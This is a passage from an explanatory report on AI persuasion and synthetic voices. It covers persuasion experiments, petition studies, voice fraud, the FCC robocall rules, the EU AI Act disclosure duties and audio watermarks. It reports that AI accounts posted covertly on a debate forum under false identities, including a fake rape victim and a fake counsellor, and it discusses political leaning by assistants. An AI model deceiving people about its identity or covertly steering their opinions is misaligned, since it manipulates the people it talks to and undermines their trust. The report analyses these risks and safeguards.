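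By contrast, AI arguments ranked higher in one field experiment than in a lab test. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research group Forethought, compares two tests of GPT-4o's arguments in the style of a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In OpenAI's internal test, paid raters placed the arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. Researchers in Zurich then posted covertly on the forum itself, and their accounts reached the 98th percentile of real users. The first percentile is based on raters' opinions and the second on readers' reactions, so the two can't be compared directly. The covert accounts also lied about who they were, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. Manipulators would use such lies, but an ethical lab study would not allow them. Even so, the forum's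 readers had come looking for arguments, which made it easier to get their attention.

Linch still gives more weight to how few effects are visible in the world, and puts current AI somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion. Persuasion here includes building relationships, spreading ideas to a mass audience and deceiving people, as well as winning an argument.

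The attention argument, though strong against cold calls, is weak against assistants because people start those conversations themselves. Suppose that, in a given week, 1 percent of the 150 million people who talk to ChatGPT had one political conversation in which it leaned to one side, and that each conversation had GPT-4o's lasting effect of 0.82 points. About 12,300 people would change their minds, nearly 600 times as many as from the million cold calls. The assumed effect is generous, because OpenAI's experiment set out to shift opinions and an accidental lean might do less. But GPT-4o did shift opinions about feminism when Frantzi and colleagues gave it no side to defend. By this estimate, the company that runs a popular assistant has far more potential influence than a campaign that makes cold calls.

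### Changing minds and getting people to act

Campaigns usually want votes, money or signatures, and a change in people's opinions may not predict these well. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, published in April 2026, reports two experiments in which 14,779 British adults talked with AI models for about seven minutes. People whose AI argued for a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, were more likely to sign it than people who had discussed something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 points in the other. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website.

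The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. Filling the conversation with information about the issue worked well for changing opinions but was the worst strategy for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. Letting the AI combine all the strategies was best for signatures, at 23.7 points.

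These correlations are less conclusive than they look. With 15 data points, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.55. With eight, the interval around 0.18 runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures, which makes any correlation harder to detect. And the correlations compare versions of the AI rather than individual people, so they don't rule out that people whose opinions changed were more likely to sign. The study does establish that ranking voices or models by their effect on opinions can't replace ranking them by their effect on behaviour.

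The study also found that the AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, and gained signatures mainly among those who already did. This bears on the attention argument because a party or charity already has its supporters' phone numbers, often has their permission to call, and can expect more of them to stay on the line. Synthetic voices may therefore be easiest to use for getting sympathisers to act, where the effects are also large. The researchers suspect that exposure or engagement is the main bottleneck. They paid their participants, and nobody in these experiments received an unexpected call. Signing a petition also takes almost no money or effort, so the results may not extend to voting or large donations.

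### Why fraud needs a false identity

Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. When a caller claims to be a relative in trouble and asks for money, the listener's only reason to pay is who the caller is, and that reason disappears if the caller turns out to be someone else. An argument about taxes, by contrast, can be just as good from a stranger or a machine. In an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, labeling a message as AI-written did little to reduce its persuasive effect.

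The difference determines which safeguards work. A person can defeat an impostor by checking the caller's identity, for example by hanging up and ringing the impersonated relative on a known number. That check doesn't protect against a caller that truthfully says, "I'm an AI calling for the campaign," and then argues well. Fraud also needs to succeed far less often than a political campaign does. At the costs assumed above, a million AI calls come to about $13,300, so a fraudster who took $5,000 from each victim would profit after three.

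In the best-known political case, thousands of voters received a robocall with an AI-generated voice of President Joe Biden before the New Hampshire presidential primary of January 2024. The call suggested that they skip the primary and "save" their votes for the general election, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report. The same advice from an unknown voice would have had little authority. It is not known how many people stayed at home because of the call. Such deception doesn't require cloning, and in 2020 tens of thousands of prospective voters in majority-Black areas received robocalls containing a false warning.

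Complaint figures give only a rough idea of the scale of fraud by voice. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, receives more complaints about illegal robocalls than about any other issue, according to its draft order *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026). But those complaints cover nuisance calls as well as fraud, and the FCC uses "robocall" for automated texts and recordings of real people as well as for synthetic speech. Even a separate count of synthetic voices would include only those that victims noticed. Such figures could therefore rise because the public has become more suspicious, or stay flat because cloned voices have become more convincing.

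### American rules on artificial voices

In the United States, the main protection is consent. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act requires anyone who calls a mobile phone with an artificial or prerecorded voice to get the recipient's permission first, except in an emergency or under an exemption. In February 2024, shortly after the New Hampshire robocall, the FCC voted unanimously to confirm that this rule covers AI-generated voices, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

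The rule targets the number of calls placed, the first term of the calculation, so it applies to honest and dishonest callers alike. Regulators can use it to punish a deceptive campaign without proving that anyone believed the message, and the Associated Press reports significant fines after past elections. But a criminal who intends to steal won't ask for consent, and regulators may not be able to punish them. The rule also doesn't cover what an AI may argue once a person has agreed to be called, or conversations that people start themselves with an assistant.

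On 31 August 2026, the conservative group Club for Growth asked the FCC to let callers use artificial voices, including AI-generated ones, for noncommercial political calls to mobile phones without the recipient's consent. The request covers calling parties in general, according to the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026). Callers could ring a line no more than three times in 30 days and would have to offer an automated way to opt out, conditions that already apply to noncommercial recorded calls to home landlines. Club for Growth argues that the present rules chill political speech and that AI calls could reach more voters in more languages.

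The limit of three calls a month applies to each caller, so a voter of interest to ten groups could receive 30. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". The privacy group EPIC urged the FCC to reject the petition entirely, arguing that an unwanted call is no less intrusive for being political. The request was still pending on 20 October, two weeks before the midterms. If the FCC granted it, influence would not rise in proportion to the number of calls, because people who received dozens would probably stop answering their phones. They would then also miss calls from human canvassers and doctors' surgeries.

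Withdrawing consent could also become harder. The FCC's draft order for its 30 September 2026 meeting would let callers treat a request to stop as covering only one category of informational call. It would also let them choose a single method for making the request. Banks and consumer groups supported the narrower opt-out because a customer who stops payment reminders may still want fraud alerts. The single method is more of a problem with conversational AI, because a person who tells an AI caller "don't ring me again" might find that the words had no legal effect if the company accepted only a keypress or a form.

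A disclosure rule would address a different problem by telling people what they are talking to. In September 2024, the FCC (2024) proposed requiring callers to tell consumers when a call is AI-generated, but it doesn't appear to have adopted the proposal. Such a rule would probably reduce the share of people who stay on the line, as an opening disclosure did in the sales and trucking experiments. It would do much less to protect those who stayed. The FCC tries to stop criminals partly by keeping the phone companies that carry their calls off the network. Every voice provider must register its precautions in a central database, and in July 2026 the FCC (2026) voted on proposals to keep bad actors out of it. This approach can block fraud without anyone having to judge whether a voice is synthetic.

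State law fills some of the gaps. Many states regulate political deepfakes, AI-generated or altered recordings that make real people appear to say or do things they didn't. Some state and federal laws against deception and voter intimidation would still apply if the FCC granted Club for Growth's request. These laws suit a case like New Hampshire's, which involved a real person's voice and a misleading message. They mostly don't cover a pleasant voice that belongs to nobody and makes a true but one-sided argument. State laws also vary, while calls cross state lines.

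### European disclosure duties

The European Union requires disclosure as a safeguard. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, companies must design systems that talk to people to tell them they are dealing with an AI, unless that is already obvious. Developers must mark synthetic audio in a form that software can read. Anyone who uses a deepfake must reveal that it is artificial. Daws (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force* that these duties have applied to developers and users of AI since August 2026.

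Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable mark, and a company that fails to comply now risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The European Parliament adopted a package of changes to the Act in June. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the package more cosmetic than real and says it mainly bought Brussels time.

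Article 50 of the EU AI Act leaves a gap for recorded persuasion. A live AI caller must identify itself as AI, and a clone of a politician's voice must be disclosed as a deepfake. A radio spot in a synthetic voice that resembles no real person arguably falls under neither rule, so the only label it must carry may be a machine-readable mark that listeners can't hear.

Where a spoken disclosure applies, it will help people who object to dealing with machines or who would have trusted the caller as a person, but it is unlikely to make the caller's arguments much less effective. Article 50 requires the AI to disclose that it is an AI, but not its aim. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, only a notice that included the aim weakened the chatbot's influence.

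### Watermarks and developers' own limits

An audio watermark is a pattern that people can't hear but matching software can detect. On 31 July 2026 OpenAI added one, called SynthID, to supported audio from GPT-Live, both in ChatGPT and in products that other companies build on GPT-Live. The public can check a file with OpenAI's verification tool, and organisations can build the check into their own systems. A newsroom that receives a suspicious recording of a candidate could use the check to show that the speech came from OpenAI's software.

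The watermark does little to help someone during a phone call, who has no file to upload and would learn the result too late. Telephone networks also compress and filter sound, which might damage the watermark. A positive result is strong evidence that a voice is synthetic, but a negative one means only that the tool found no OpenAI watermark. Fraudsters can use other software, so people could trust a file that passes the check more than they should. The watermark also identifies only the source of the sound, so it can't show whether the words are honest.

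OpenAI also restricts GPT-Live to a set of predefined voices and blocks it from imitating real people. This directly hinders impersonation fraud with OpenAI's product, but commercial cloning tools remain available elsewhere. Preset voices don't limit persuasion, which doesn't depend on sounding like a particular person. GPT-Live's safeguards can steer the model or end a conversation when they detect unsafe output. But a sentence urging someone to support a policy isn't unsafe in itself, and a political lean would show up only across thousands of conversations.

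A developer would have to look for such a lean to find it, and the published record suggests that persuasion has become less of a priority. In 2024 OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o's voice could shift party preferences, and Anthropic compared Claude 3's written arguments with people's and found them roughly equally persuasive, according to Linch. For GPT-Live, OpenAI lists self-harm, psychosis and mania, emotional reliance, violence and sexual content as its areas of safety testing. OpenAI may test persuasion without publishing the results, but outsiders have no figure for GPT-Live to compare with GPT-4o's 5.74 points.

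The UK AI Security Institute has taken over some of this work, but its large experiments use written conversation. OpenAI is already monitoring emotional reliance among GPT-Live's users over the longer term, and it could study political influence similarly. It could ask volunteers for their opinions before and after several weeks of ordinary use, then compare them with people who used a version instructed to stay neutral.
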